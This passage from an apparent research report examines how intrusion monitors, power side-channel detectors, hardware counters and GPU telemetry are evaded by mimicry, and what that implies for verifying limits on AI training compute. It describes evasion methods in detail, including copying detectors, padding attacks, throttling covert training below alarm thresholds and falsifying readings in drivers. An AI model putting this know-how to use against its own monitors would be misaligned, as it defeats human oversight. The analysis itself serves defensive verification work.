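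Mutz and colleagues hoped that two monitors would be much harder for an intruder to satisfy than one. Goyal and colleagues tried three of their detectors together, and a single disguise got past all of them. All three used the same record of the computer's activity, so the result is weaker evidence about pairs of monitors that measure different things.

Most of these experiments gave the attacker the logs the detector had learned from. An outside intruder is unlikely to have those logs, but a state being monitored in its own data centre probably would. In a live demonstration, the researchers also tested an attacker who knew only which browser the victim used and had to guess at plausible web sites. None of the three detectors raised an alarm, though one ranked some of the attacker's decoy browsing among the most unusual activity on the machine.

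### Judging the pieces

Goyal and colleagues suggested that detectors should judge individual nodes or links, since extra activity elsewhere in the graph would then do little to hide a suspicious one. Later tests supported this, at least against the 2023 attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports that a 2025 benchmark found such detectors largely unaffected by it. In the paper's own test, which used the code Goyal and colleagues had released, the attack mostly failed again.

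Other detectors have also withstood versions of the attack. *MirGuard* (2025) describes one that learns from deliberately altered graphs as well as genuine ones. Under manipulation, its AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell by less than 10%, and it used about as much computing as existing detectors. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what each kind of program normally does and how far that behaviour may vary. It can then detect an intruder who copies the behaviour of a different kind of program, because activity that is normal for a browser may be unusual for a printing service. Its performance remained stable when its developers applied the 2023 attack to one standard dataset.

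These results are encouraging, but the attack was designed for an earlier generation of detectors, so they don't show how well the finer detectors would withstand an attack designed for them. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* acknowledges this and names such adapted attacks as the next thing to test.

Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026), in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, ran such a test on four detectors that judge individual nodes. Their disguises reduced recall, the share of malicious nodes that a detector flags, by 59% on average and to zero in the worst case, and needed about a seventh as much added activity as earlier methods. They focused on attackers who know or can infer which detector they face and can check whether a disguise has worked. Such attackers could still evade detectors that judge single nodes, although the old attack was less effective against these detectors than against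 those that judge whole graphs.

One of the four, Flash, had done better two years earlier in *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024), where it still detected an attack after the researchers added some normal activity around it. Their own detector, CAPTAIN, did better still, as the disguise did not affect it at all. CAPTAIN applies adjustable rules about what information may flow where instead of looking for anomalies. It also evaluates each event immediately, so later activity can't dilute the evidence as it can for a detector that waits to evaluate a whole graph. However, a rule can only forbid what its author has thought of. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites an analysis in which small changes to a command evaded many publicly shared detection rules. The survey found that neither learned detectors nor rules were inherently robust in the settings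 researchers had tested.

The finer detectors also have practical problems. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading provenance detectors in a common framework and concluded that none was viable for practical use, despite published detection rates close to perfect. Many of the detectors raised more alerts than anyone could investigate. Earlier evaluations had counted thousands of nodes in the standard datasets as malicious, but Bilot and Pasquier describe a manual check that found between 41 and 123. Several detectors also gave very different results when rerun with identical settings. A much simpler neural network matched the best of them on five of seven datasets and was fast enough to work in real time.

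Bilot and Pasquier add that the standard datasets may be too easy, because they mix conspicuous attacks with artificial background activity. Activity in real organisations is messier, which makes intrusions harder to pick out and may also make them easier to disguise. Goyal and colleagues at first had to add 85% to a normal graph to evade a detector that had learned from one person's browsing, but only 1.5% when it had learned from the activity of whole computers.

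## Can a monitor's blind spots be found in advance?

Most tests of the monitors described so far covered only disguises the testers had thought of. Wagner and Soto's search allowed unlimited filler, but they had to specify the useful steps of the attack, so the search could miss other ways of achieving the same goal.

In *Automated Discovery of Mimicry Attacks*, Giffin, Jha and Miller (2006) specified an attack by the damage it would do rather than by its steps. They then had a computer search everything that a monitor accepted for a way to do that damage. When the search found nothing, this proved, within a simplified model of the computer, that the monitor would catch every variant of the attack, including variants that nobody had yet invented.

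### Defining an attack by its effect

An attacker can pad an attack with filler or replace one system call with another that does the same job, so a list of attack sequences is never complete. But all the versions leave the machine in the same bad condition, and Giffin and colleagues defined attacks by that condition. They modelled the operating system as a set of facts that matter to security, such as whose rights a program is using, which files it has open and who may change each file. They specified the values of these facts when a program starts and how each system call changes them. An attack's effect, E, is a statement about the facts, for example that the program has turned into a command line with administrator rights, and any sequence of calls that makes E true counts as an attack.

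One of the rules covers setuid, a call that changes whose rights a program is using. A program with administrator rights can use it to become any user, while a program without them can only switch to an identity it already holds in reserve. In every other case the call changes nothing, so it is filler. The rules therefore identify filler automatically, whereas Wagner and Soto had gone through Linux's calls by hand.

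### An exhaustive search

Model checking searches all the states a system can reach to find out whether any of them is forbidden. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. Their 2007 Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, explains that engineers now use it on chip designs, communication protocols and device drivers.

A lift that serves three floors, with doors that are open or closed and a cabin that is moving or still, has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. A model checker starts with the lift at rest on the ground floor, follows every possible button press and looks for a state in which the doors are open while the cabin moves. If it finds one, it prints the presses that led there, called a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding one, no sequence of button presses can make the lift move with its doors open.

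The main difficulty is that the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact in the model. Giffin and colleagues needed 119 such facts, which allow about 7 × 10^35 combinations. Model checkers handle this by omitting inessential detail and using compact formulas that each represent a huge number of states.

Giffin and colleagues used the model checker to try to prove □¬E ("E is never true") for every sequence in A, the set that the monitor accepts. The toy record a b c e c a d can show both possible outcomes. Suppose that call b unlocks a cash box, e locks it, d empties it if it is unlocked, and a and c do nothing. The box starts locked, and E becomes true once someone empties it. A monitor that checks only pairs accepts "b c a d", a theft that the search soon finds. A monitor that also checks triples accepts only strings copied from the record, where e always locks the box between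 b and d. The search runs out of strings without finding a theft, which proves that this monitor catches every one.

### Fifteen answers

Giffin and colleagues tested stide, the monitor that stores whole sequences, on four programs with known security holes. They were wu-ftpd, the file server that Wagner and Soto had studied; restore, which recovers files from backups; traceroute, which traces the path of data across a network; and passwd, which changes passwords. The attacker had four possible goals, three of which involved the file that lists a computer's user accounts. The table gives each result and its computation time in seconds.

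| Attacker's goal | wu-ftpd | restore | traceroute | passwd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a root shell | missed (0.34) | missed (0.75) | always caught (2.38) | always caught (2.70) |
| Write to the accounts file | missed (0.39) | missed (0.73) | missed (1.33) | part of its normal job |
| Let any user change the accounts file | always caught (39.10) | always caught (74.41) | always caught (0.90) | missed (2.02) |
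| Become the owner of the accounts file | always caught (41.11) | always caught (65.21) | always caught (1.15) | missed (1.81) |

Of the 15 meaningful combinations, the monitor caught every variant in eight and missed at least one in seven. Finding a miss took between 0.34 and 2.02 seconds. Proving that the monitor caught every variant took up to 74 seconds, because a proof has to cover every path, while a search for a miss can stop at the first counterexample.

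The search found every attack that earlier researchers had built by hand, and one against restore that they had missed. They had not tried every goal on every program because each attempt took a lot of work. They also could not show that a goal was unreachable, only that they had not yet found a route to it.

Knowing which goals an attacker can reach also helps a designer decide what to fix. Stide did badly at protecting the accounts file against rewriting because it ignores the arguments of calls, and almost every program opens a file and then writes to it. Giffin and colleagues used a short demonstration program to compare stide with three other designs, including one that tracked return addresses. None of the four stopped an attacker from opening a root shell, and only stide and the design that tracked return addresses protected the accounts file in that program. For those goals, tracking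 return addresses gave the program no more protection than stide did.

### What the proofs depend on

A proof holds only for the database the search examined. Giffin and colleagues could not obtain Wagner and Soto's training records for wu-ftpd, so they used older ones from Forrest's group. With these, the search found an attack that had reportedly been impossible before, evidently the root shell that Wagner and Soto had to give up. In the cash-box example, one extra run of "b c a" in the training record would overturn the proof. Anyone who retrains a monitor, or lets it keep learning, has to repeat the search.

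The proof also depends on the model of the operating system. Giffin and colleagues built theirs by hand, chose which facts to include and did not prove that it matched Linux. Mistakes that produce false attacks are easier to discover than mistakes that hide real ones, because a researcher can run a reported attack on an isolated computer and see whether it works. If the search finds no attack, there is nothing to run, and a model that omits an important fact can make an unsafe monitor look safe. According to Giffin and colleagues, an earlier project had rigorously proved that its specification of a Unix security kernel matched the real kernel, but the work was so difficult that few others had attempted it.

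They assumed that the attacker controls the program completely and from the start. This makes the proofs stronger, because a monitor that catches such an attacker will also catch a weaker one. But when the search finds an attack that the monitor misses, an ordinary intruder might be unable to carry it out. The assumption is about right for a state running its own software.

None of these proofs covers false alarms, so a monitor that rejected everything would pass them all. Designers could avoid false alarms by deriving the monitor from the program's code, so that it accepted everything the program could legitimately do. But Inoue and Somayaji pointed out that, if two monitors watch the same features, the one derived from code accepts at least as many mimicry attacks as the one that learned from records. It also accepts any hostile behaviour already written into the program.

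### Why a single score was not enough

Before this work, researchers often compared monitors by their average branching factor. They divided system calls into safe and potentially dangerous ones, ran the program and counted, at each step, how many dangerous calls the monitor would have accepted next. The score is the total divided by the number of steps, and lower is better. For example, counts of 3, 0, 1 and 0 over four steps give a score of 1. Giffin had also used the measure in *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, which reports that the score for procmail, a mail-handling program, fell from 14.2 to 0.8 when the monitor kept track of which part of the program had called which.

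A low score can be misleading because it covers only the next call. Suppose d is the only dangerous call in the cash-box example, and the program makes calls b, c, e and c during the measurement. The monitor that checks only pairs would not have accepted d immediately after any of these, so it gets a perfect score of 0, but it still accepts "b c a d". Giffin and colleagues pointed out that such a score also depends on the input the program receives during the measurement, and cannot describe an attack that needs several calls in order.

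In *A Formal Framework for Program Anomaly Detection*, Shu, Yao and Ryder (2015) found that no existing measure suited every type of detector and proposed a more general one. It is based on how many different runs of a program, recorded instruction by instruction, the monitor cannot tell apart. They also proved that a monitor that can distinguish any two runs must be as powerful, in the theoretical sense, as the program it watches. Practical monitors record much less because recording every instruction would slow the program too much. Even the ideal monitor would need someone to specify which runs are normal.

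### What a proof for AI computing would need

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparable proof for an AI compute monitor. Such a proof would first need a definition of the prohibited effect. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the effect might be that someone has spent more than 10^24 FLOP updating the weights of one model. If an agreement permits small training runs, updating weights is normal behaviour, so the definition has to set a limit on the total. Writing to the accounts file could not count as an attack on passwd for the same reason, since the program normally does that. The total may build up over months and across thousands of chips. It would also have to include updates to any weights added alongside the original ones, because low-rank adaptation trains only the added weights and leaves the originals unchanged.

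Existing monitors do not measure this effect directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a test in which a chip ran the computations for training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The monitor still flagged every stretch of the run. This mistake is safer than missing real training, but it means an alarm does not prove that anyone has trained a model.

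The proof would also need a complete description of what the monitor accepts. For stide, this description is a finite table, which Giffin and colleagues turned into a network of 1,477 states for wu-ftpd. The power monitor in the 2026 paper reduces each five seconds of current to 25 numbers and combines 500 decision trees into a score. In principle, an analyst could work out every combination of those 25 numbers that it accepts.

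Determining which computations could produce those numbers is much harder. A system call has documented effects on files and user rights, but no similar documentation covers the current a chip draws for every program someone might write for it. The current also varied between days when the chip was doing the same declared work, so a proof would probably have to show that any training beyond the limit has only a small probability of producing readings that the monitor accepts.

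An agreement could make the task easier by requiring operators to declare every workload, which would give inspectors a fixed list of permitted work to record. The proof would then depend on those recordings, much as Giffin and colleagues' results depended on training data. If an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording, the monitor could learn to accept training as normal, and no false alarms would reveal the problem.

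Rahman and Tajdari argue from the physics of training that an evader can spread out the extra energy that the backward pass uses, or train less, but cannot eliminate it. Their tests are consistent with this but could not cover every possible disguise. Detection is still not guaranteed, because a chip that trains on a third as much text may use no more energy than one doing only inference. But the argument suggests that inspectors could limit how much training fits into a given amount of energy.

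It may be easier to prove a limit on hidden computing than to prove that a monitor can detect every disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites another 2026 paper that derives such a bound from power draw, and notes that the bound becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work. The bound would have to be very tight for a large data centre. Scher and colleagues' estimate implies that even if inspectors could prove that an operator with 16,000 H100 chips was hiding no more than 5% of its computing, the hidden part could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

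## Are power draw and other physical signals harder to imitate?

The monitors described so far ran on the same computer as the intruder or relied on that computer's records of its own activity. An engineer can also measure a computer from outside, through the current it draws or the electromagnetic waves it gives off. Such a monitor needs no connection that an intruder could use to break into it. The intruder also can't run anything without drawing current, so the only way to change the readings is to change what the processor does.

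### Reading a program from its current

A processor works by switching transistors on and off, and each switch draws a little current. Which transistors switch depends on the instructions and data, so the current rises and falls in a pattern that depends on the program. An engineer can record this pattern by putting a small resistor in the supply line and measuring the voltage across it, which is proportional to the current.

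The closer the probe is to the processor, the clearer the pattern. At the wall outlet, the signal also includes power used by the fans, the disks and the power supply. Engineers can remove some of this noise by splitting the recording into its component frequencies and keeping only those that matter. *Exploring Power Side-Channel Challenges in Embedded Systems Security* (Narimani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Large spikes in its power trace interfered with the small ones that came from writing to memory. Because the two had different frequencies, filtering left only the memory activity.

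Like the sendmail monitor of 1996, a power monitor learns from normal runs of a program. It then scores each new stretch of signal by how likely it is to come from the genuine program, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a set threshold.

*WattsUpDoc* (Clark, Ransford and colleagues, 2013) describes an early power-monitoring system for hospital equipment. Some manufacturers forbid hospitals to install antivirus software on medical devices, but a hospital can measure the power a device draws from the wall without altering the device. The researchers tested the system on a pharmacy machine that mixes intravenous feeds and an industrial computer made for electrical substations. They reduced every five seconds of signal to 18 numbers, eight describing its general shape and ten its energy in different frequency bands. The 2026 power monitor for AI chips works in much the same way. Unlike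 the sendmail monitor, WattsUpDoc learned from examples of abnormal as well as normal activity.

On familiar malware, the system classified at least 94% of samples correctly on the mixing machine and 98% on the substation computer. On malware absent from its training data, accuracy fell to 84.2% and 91.3%. Clark and colleagues compared this with 55% for a commercial antivirus product. But they limited their claims to malware designed without a power monitor in mind, and accepted that a determined, well-funded adversary could design an attack to evade it. They also relied on the machines doing a few repetitive jobs, because they thought it impractical to infer everything a general-purpose computer was doing from its power use. An AI chip that serves one declared model all day might be predictable enough for this approach, but a data centre that rents chips to thousands of customers is much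 closer to a general-purpose computer.

Researchers have since tried to extract more from power traces. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, covers work on recovering machine-learning models, tracking what users do and identifying individual instructions, all of which it treats as attacks. Under an arms-control agreement, a trace detailed enough to expose a disguise might also expose a company's model or a government's secrets, so the monitored country would have a legitimate reason to ask for a less detailed one.

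### Malware that looked normal from outside

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested whether power monitors deserved their reputation for security. They used five control programs, each about 200 to 3,000 instructions long, and a small ARM processor of a type common in industrial controllers, running at 10 MHz. One program planned the path of a robot arm, one kept aircraft from colliding, two came from a drone and one came from a self-driving car simulator. The researchers tried to hide five kinds of malicious code in each program. This code was 8 to 119 instructions long and either falsified inputs, overwrote outputs, changed control settings, stored data or leaked it.

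The monitors were sensitive to undisguised changes. They could detect the insertion of a single instruction that did nothing, and in the collision program an insertion lowered the average confidence score from 0.99 to 0.87. Yet Han and colleagues found a working disguise in all 150 combinations they tested, which included three types of detector and two ways of representing the signal.

They measured success by dividing the disguised program's average score by the genuine program's, so 1 means the two looked equally normal. The disguised programs scored at least 0.995 in every combination. The same malicious code without the disguise averaged between 0.76 and 0.90 against one detector, depending on the attack.

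These scores come from the processor on which the researchers had developed the disguises. On a second processor of the same model, the average fell to about 0.93. Han and colleagues considered this high enough to pass, but elsewhere they say that a one-instruction change that lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.93 could be detected. An owner who set a strict threshold might therefore have caught many of the disguises on the second processor.

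The disguises were much less effective when the attacker guessed the wrong family of detector. A disguise made for one neural network scored above 0.9 on another, but disguises made for a neural network and used against an older statistical method, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.82, which is about as suspicious as malicious code with no disguise. Keeping the type of detector secret, or running two unrelated types together, would have been a better defence than anything in the detectors' training. When the researchers retrained their detectors on examples of the disguises and attacked again, between 97% and 100% of the malicious signals still escaped detection.

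Most of the attacker's effort went into preparation, which required an identical processor, a copy of the control program, a way to load altered software onto the target, and many trial runs. An outsider might struggle to get all of these. A state with its own data centre might have everything it needed except the detector.

The experiment is less informative about how much an evader can hide. The malicious code did its damage in a few dozen instructions, and none of it was longer than about half the program around it. Someone hiding AI training would have to conceal weeks of arithmetic. The experiment shows that isolating a monitor and having it measure physical signals doesn't make it safe, but it doesn't show that anyone can conceal a heavy workload inside a light one.

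Han and colleagues suggested measuring power and electromagnetic emissions together, expecting the combination to be harder to fool. But they noted that both signals come from the same circuits and may be closely correlated, so a disguise that works on one might work on the other. A similar problem arose in the work of Goyal and colleagues, where three graph detectors shared one record of activity. For a GPU cluster, pairing power with a less closely related signal, such as traffic between servers, might help more than pairing it with electromagnetic emissions.

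### From a test board to a server hall

Most research on power monitoring used simple chips on low-noise boards. Narimani and colleagues criticised earlier studies for testing isolated processors, sometimes on boards modified to reduce noise, and for assuming knowledge that an investigator would rarely have. They added that results from one board often don't hold on another, even with the same processor. Their own filtering method needed no prior study of the same device and worked on unmodified commercial devices, including one with a 1 GHz processor, which they believed to be a first for this kind of work.

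A modern GPU runs at a similar or higher speed but carries out many thousands of operations at once, and a cluster contains thousands of GPUs. Han and colleagues could follow individual instructions by sampling the current four times per tick of a slow clock, but no probe on a server's supply line could do that for GPUs. A GPU monitor has to rely on broader patterns, such as the current rising and falling with the steps of a training run. These patterns give an evader more freedom over the details, but they also reflect how much work the chips are doing, which is harder to change without giving up some of the work.

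The differences between boards can hinder both inspectors and evaders. A monitor trained in a laboratory may raise false alarms in a real server hall, and a disguise rehearsed on one server may fail on the next. Data centres reduce this problem by buying large numbers of identical servers, which helps inspectors calibrate their monitors and evaders rehearse their disguises.

### Counters inside the processor

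Modern processors also contain performance counters, which tally events such as memory accesses, wrongly predicted branches and instructions of different types. Programmers use them to find out why software is slow. Reading the counters takes almost no processing time, so researchers proposed hardware malware detectors that run all the time and check the counts for patterns typical of malicious programs.

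Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues (2017), in *RHMD*, tested such detectors on 3,000 malicious and 554 ordinary Windows programs. They assumed the attacker had access to a machine with a similar detector and could train a copy of it by feeding it programs and recording its verdicts. The copies of the simpler detectors agreed with the originals more than 99% of the time. The researchers then used the copies to choose harmless instructions to add to the malware. Against a simple detector, this hid most of the malware and made it about 10% slower. Against a neural network, adding more instructions worked about 80% of the time. Instructions chosen at random had no useful effect, so the attack depended on knowing the detector.

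When retrained, a simple detector could recognise disguised malware only by missing more ordinary malware. A retrained neural network caught both, but the researchers copied it and evaded it again. After seven rounds of retraining and evasion, the network could no longer separate malware from normal programs. However, each round also slowed the malware, because the attacker had to add more instructions.

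*HMD-Hardener* (2021) reports a similar first round. An attack cut a counter-based detector's accuracy from 82% to 18.1%, and retraining on the attack brought it back to 81.2%. This is encouraging for a defender who faces the same attack again, but the neural network in the 2017 experiment also recovered after its first round, so the result doesn't show that the retrained detector would withstand a new attack.

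A state could easily tolerate a 10% slowdown, but that figure may be a poor guide to how much disguising AI training would slow it. Malware doesn't need a particular mix of instructions to be malicious, so an attacker can add other instructions without changing the harmful part. Training does need its backward passes, so diluting them with other work on a busy chip takes time away from training. Counters are also easier to spoof than the readings of an external probe.

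### Why an unpredictable monitor is harder to copy

Since the attacks depended on copying the detector, Khasawneh and colleagues designed one that was hard to copy. It contains several detectors that examine different features, such as instruction types or memory accesses, over shorter or longer periods. It switches among them at random, so the attacker never knows which one will check the next stretch of activity.

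Suppose two detectors disagree about 30% of programs and the monitor tosses a coin to choose between them. Any prediction of the verdict on those programs will be wrong half the time, so an attacker's copy will mispredict at least 15% of all verdicts, however many the attacker collects. With a single fixed detector, collecting more verdicts can reduce the error to almost nothing. The attacker's minimum error rises as the detectors disagree more. Khasawneh and colleagues measured an error of about 25% for a pool of six detectors.

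A pool of detectors also makes a disguise less likely to work by luck. A program has to look normal to every detector that might examine it, and fewer programs do when the detectors differ more. In the experiments, malware that the attacker had altered using an inaccurate copy could no longer hide reliably, and larger and more varied pools resisted evasion better.

Adding three detectors to a prototype processor increased its area by only 1.72% and its power use by 0.78%. The loss of accuracy may matter more, because with no attacker present, the pool is as accurate as the average of its members, which is worse than always using the best one. Detectors that never made mistakes would never disagree, so an attacker could copy the pool easily. The design therefore works best with mediocre detectors that make different mistakes. It averages their verdicts over many periods to make up for these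 errors.

Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knew exactly which detectors were in the pool could still evade all of them, though the evasive program would run much more slowly. They left this case out of their threat model and suggested that later research could address it by keeping a large set of possible detectors and regularly drawing a new pool from it. *Stochastic-HMDs* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2021) proposed running the detector at a voltage so low that its calculations contain random errors, which makes it unpredictable to the attacker even without a pool.

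For GPU clusters, the most useful lesson from this work is probably that inspectors benefit from having a secret they can replace. A state might insist on examining any monitor before it enters a data centre, and would then know every detector in the pool. But inspectors could still keep secret which detectors they will apply to future recordings and which new ones they will add. Inoue and Somayaji's random mask offered the same kind of protection for system calls.

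A long training run also makes disguised work easier to detect, but only if that work raises alarms more often than honest work does. If honest work sets off alarms in 3% of intervals and disguised work does so in 1%, the disguised work looks less suspicious than honest work.

Khasawneh and colleagues also assumed that the attacker cared about speed. They wrote that an attacker who didn't could run a normal program while advancing the malicious one arbitrarily slowly, and no anomaly detector could find it. A state can accept a much greater slowdown than a criminal can, but not an unlimited one, because a covert run that takes fifty years is no threat to an agreement.

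### Covert cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for disguised heavy computing is covert cryptocurrency mining. Miners repeat a calculation in the hope of solving a puzzle that pays a reward. On an ordinary computer, the electricity usually costs more than mining earns, so criminals secretly mine on other people's machines and leave the owners to pay for the electricity.

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) used performance counters to look for cryptomining. Mining a cryptocurrency repeats a particular algorithm millions of times, which leaves a steady pattern in the counters. The researchers recorded 28 types of event ten times a second on two laptops. They ran miners for 11 cryptocurrencies and, for comparison, 11 ordinary but mostly demanding tasks, including video calls, a computer game and molecular simulations. Five seconds of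 recording were enough for almost perfect classification. The conditions were favourable, since they recorded each program separately and restarted the computer between samples.

They considered that a miner might avoid detection by mining less or by running other calculations alongside to blur the pattern. Either would reduce the number of attempts per second, and a miner's expected income is proportional to that number. They therefore assumed that criminals would want to mine at full speed, but did not measure what a disguise would cost.

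The assumption is weaker than it looks, because the victim pays for the electricity. A miner who works at full speed and loses access after a day earns one day's income, while one who works at a tenth of the speed for a month earns three days' income. Some criminals had already used mining software that stops whenever the owner is using the computer, according to Gangwal and colleagues. Hiding this way reduced their hourly income but could increase their total income.

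Researchers have also detected mining from outside the machine. In *Cryptomining Cannot Change Its Spots*, Gangwal and Conti (2020) did so by measuring the computer's magnetic field with an ordinary smartphone. In tests mainly on two laptops, their average precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was just over 88%. MagTracer, a later system designed for GPUs, uses a three-dollar magnetic sensor. Communications of the ACM reported that it detected illicit mining with 98% accuracy on 14 GPU models, with a false-positive rate below 0.7% on each.

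MagTracer is good evidence that a cheap external sensor can recognise a heavy GPU workload, and that one method can work across many GPU models. Mining is unusually easy to recognise, though, because it repeats one calculation that resembles little else a computer does, whereas training and inference share most of their arithmetic. The 98% figure also doesn't measure how well the sensor would detect a miner who had prepared for it.

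A state's incentives also differ from a miner's. A criminal miner loses income as soon as mining slows, and can weigh that loss directly against the risk of being caught. A state that wants a particular model gets most of the benefit when training finishes. It may tolerate a large slowdown if the model will still be worth having at the end, but even a small one may be too much if a rival is about to finish first. The mining research supports the claim that disguise takes computing power, but it gives much less reason to think that the slowdown would deter a state.

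### Measuring the harm instead of the detection rate

A fast miner does the victim much more harm than a slow one, but missing either lowers the detection rate by the same amount. Engineers who protect industrial plants face the same difficulty, because an intruder can overflow a tank quickly and conspicuously or slowly and less noticeably.

Plant monitors use physical laws to predict each sensor reading from earlier readings and from the commands that the control system has sent. If a valve opens, for example, the water level should rise by a predictable amount. The gap between prediction and reading is the residual, r. The simplest test, which most earlier studies used, raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. A stateful test also remembers earlier residuals. One common version keeps a running total, S, and updates it with each new reading:

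S(new) = max(0, S(old) + |r| − δ)

The allowance δ is a little larger than the average residual in normal operation, so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold, τ. If δ is 2, τ is 5 and every reading is off by 3, S grows by 1 each time and the alarm sounds at the sixth reading. A test that compared each reading separately with a threshold of 5 would never set off the alarm.

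Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assumed an attacker who knew the physical model, the test and the threshold, and who always stayed just below it. The detection rate against such an attacker is always zero, so it can't show which monitor is better. They proposed measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the plant toward danger per unit of time, and comparing this with the average time between false alarms. If two monitors raise false alarms equally often, the better one limits the attacker to less harm.

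They applied the measure to a room-sized water-treatment plant. One stage adds acid to keep the water near a neutral pH of 7, and a pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5 against the most detailed of three physical models, and less than three minutes against either of the others. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely.

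In another stage, the attacker tried to overflow a water tank. A test that examined each reading separately could prevent this only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. A stateful test prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is a rough estimate because the plant ran without attacks for only eight hours, long enough for about three false alarms.

The attackers in these tests forged sensor readings, which is spoofing, but the measure works equally well for mimicry. Urbina and colleagues also found that attacks by someone who had taken over equipment such as pumps were harder to hide than forged readings. An attacker can choose a false number exactly, but can't perfectly predict how the water will respond to a pump. An evader who has to produce a particular power trace by running real work on chips faces a similar problem.

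For a compute monitor, the harm could be the amount of training an evader can complete each day undetected. In the earlier example of a data centre with 16,000 H100 chips, an evader would need about 73 days to reach the draft agreement's limit if the monitor held undetected training to 1% of capacity, and two years at 0.1%. Inspectors who visited every two months might find 1% good enough, but a country with ten such data centres could divide the work among them and finish in about a week.

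δ largely determines how low the percentage can go. A deviation smaller than δ never builds up in the running total, so an evader can keep it up forever. In the water tank, δ could be tiny because the level follows almost exactly from the flow in and out, but in a data centre it has to allow for all the ordinary variation in permitted work. Inspectors can lower δ by restricting what the chips may run or by predicting the power draw of declared work more accurately. Better prediction is also how the most detailed model of the water plant gained its extra minutes.

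## Can a compute monitor's readings be trusted?

Better predictions of power draw help an inspector only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips report about themselves, including power draw, temperature and memory in use. Collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip. But each reading passes through equipment and software that the chip's operator may control, so an operator trying to evade the monitor might be able to falsify the readings instead of changing the workload.

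### From the sensor to the inspector

A power reading begins at a sensor on the chip's circuit board. Firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, converts the sensor's signal into watts. A driver, which connects the chip to the server's operating system, passes the number to a monitoring program on the same server. That program sends it over the network to the inspector's computer. Someone could falsify the reading at any of these steps, and the table shows what each kind of evader could interfere with.

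| Step | Cloud customer | Data-centre operator | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | nothing | has the hardware to hand | can also study and alter it in a laboratory |
| Firmware | nothing | runs it, but the chip maker writes and signs it | may control it if a domestic company makes the chip |
| Driver and monitoring program | nothing | full control | full control |
| Network | only its own traffic | full control inside the building | full control inside the country |
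| Inspector's computer | nothing | nothing, short of a break-in | a target for its intelligence service |

A cloud customer poses little threat to the readings if the provider is honest and keeps customers out of the operating system. If the adversary is an operator or a state, the driver and the monitoring program are the weakest steps. On Manifund, a website that funds research projects, Rahman writes that some of the weaknesses are in Nvidia's software libraries, while others come with any operating system that runs alongside the monitored work. Nvidia could presumably repair its libraries, but no software update would remove the weaknesses that come with an operating system.

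*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) similarly concludes that even the H100 keeps no trustworthy record of its own use, because anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

### Three safeguards

Rahman and Tajdari name three safeguards that a hardware-enabled mechanism would have to provide before their results could apply to an operator.

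A tamper-resistant read path protects the reading as it travels from the sensor to the monitoring program. The program would get its numbers from verified firmware or a sealed-off part of the chip, never from software that the operator can edit. Without this safeguard, the operator could falsify a reading before the other two safeguards protect it.

Signed telemetry protects the reading on its way to the inspector. The chip signs each message with a secret key. The inspector can check the signature, but nobody without the key can produce one. The inspector also keeps issuing new random numbers, and the chip must include the latest one in its next signed message, so an old message fails the check if an operator sends it again. This protection depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart discussed chips that would prove their location in a similar way, and considered protecting the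 key the main security problem.

Monitoring software is verified if inspectors can confirm that the program handling the readings is the one they approved. Without this check, an operator could install a version that labels everything as inference. When the system starts, each piece of software checks the signature of the next before running it, and inspectors receive signed evidence of what is running. Inspectors could instead run the classifier on their own computers, but they would still need trustworthy software in the data centre to collect the readings.

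These safeguards can expose false readings, but they can't prevent readings from going missing. Cables fail, and operators can unplug them on purpose, so an agreement would have to state how long a chip's readings may be missing before inspectors treat the gap as a possible violation.

The safeguards also don't protect against mimicry. If an evader slows a training run until the chip draws no more power than it would when serving customers, the inspector still receives an accurate reading with a valid signature.

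### What current chips can prove

Parts of this system already exist. Chips can perform attestation, which is giving signed evidence about their own hardware and software. Nvidia says attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. Attestation thus secures the start of the path. Nvidia also offers a service called Fleet Intelligence, and says that a program on each server streams telemetry to its cloud. The telemetry includes power draw, temperature and traffic between chips. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia has published the program's code so that operators can check what it collects.

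Fleet Intelligence helps owners monitor their own chips. As a treaty monitor it would leave a gap, because even a genuine chip with authentic firmware passes its readings to a program on the operator's server, where the operator could alter them. Its coverage would also be uneven. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* says that the service collects telemetry from three generations of chips but can attest only the newer two. The H100 belongs to the oldest generation, so the service can't attest it.

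A trusted execution environment could make the readings somewhat more trustworthy. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this as an isolated part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and protects its code even if someone has taken over the operating system. Inspectors could run the monitoring program inside one and receive evidence that nobody has replaced it. But, as Intel explains, the GPU's protected mode relies on that of the server's main processor, so a weakness in the processor can undermine the GPU as well. Monfared and colleagues list several published attacks that broke such environments on main processors, and note that Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against advanced physical attacks.

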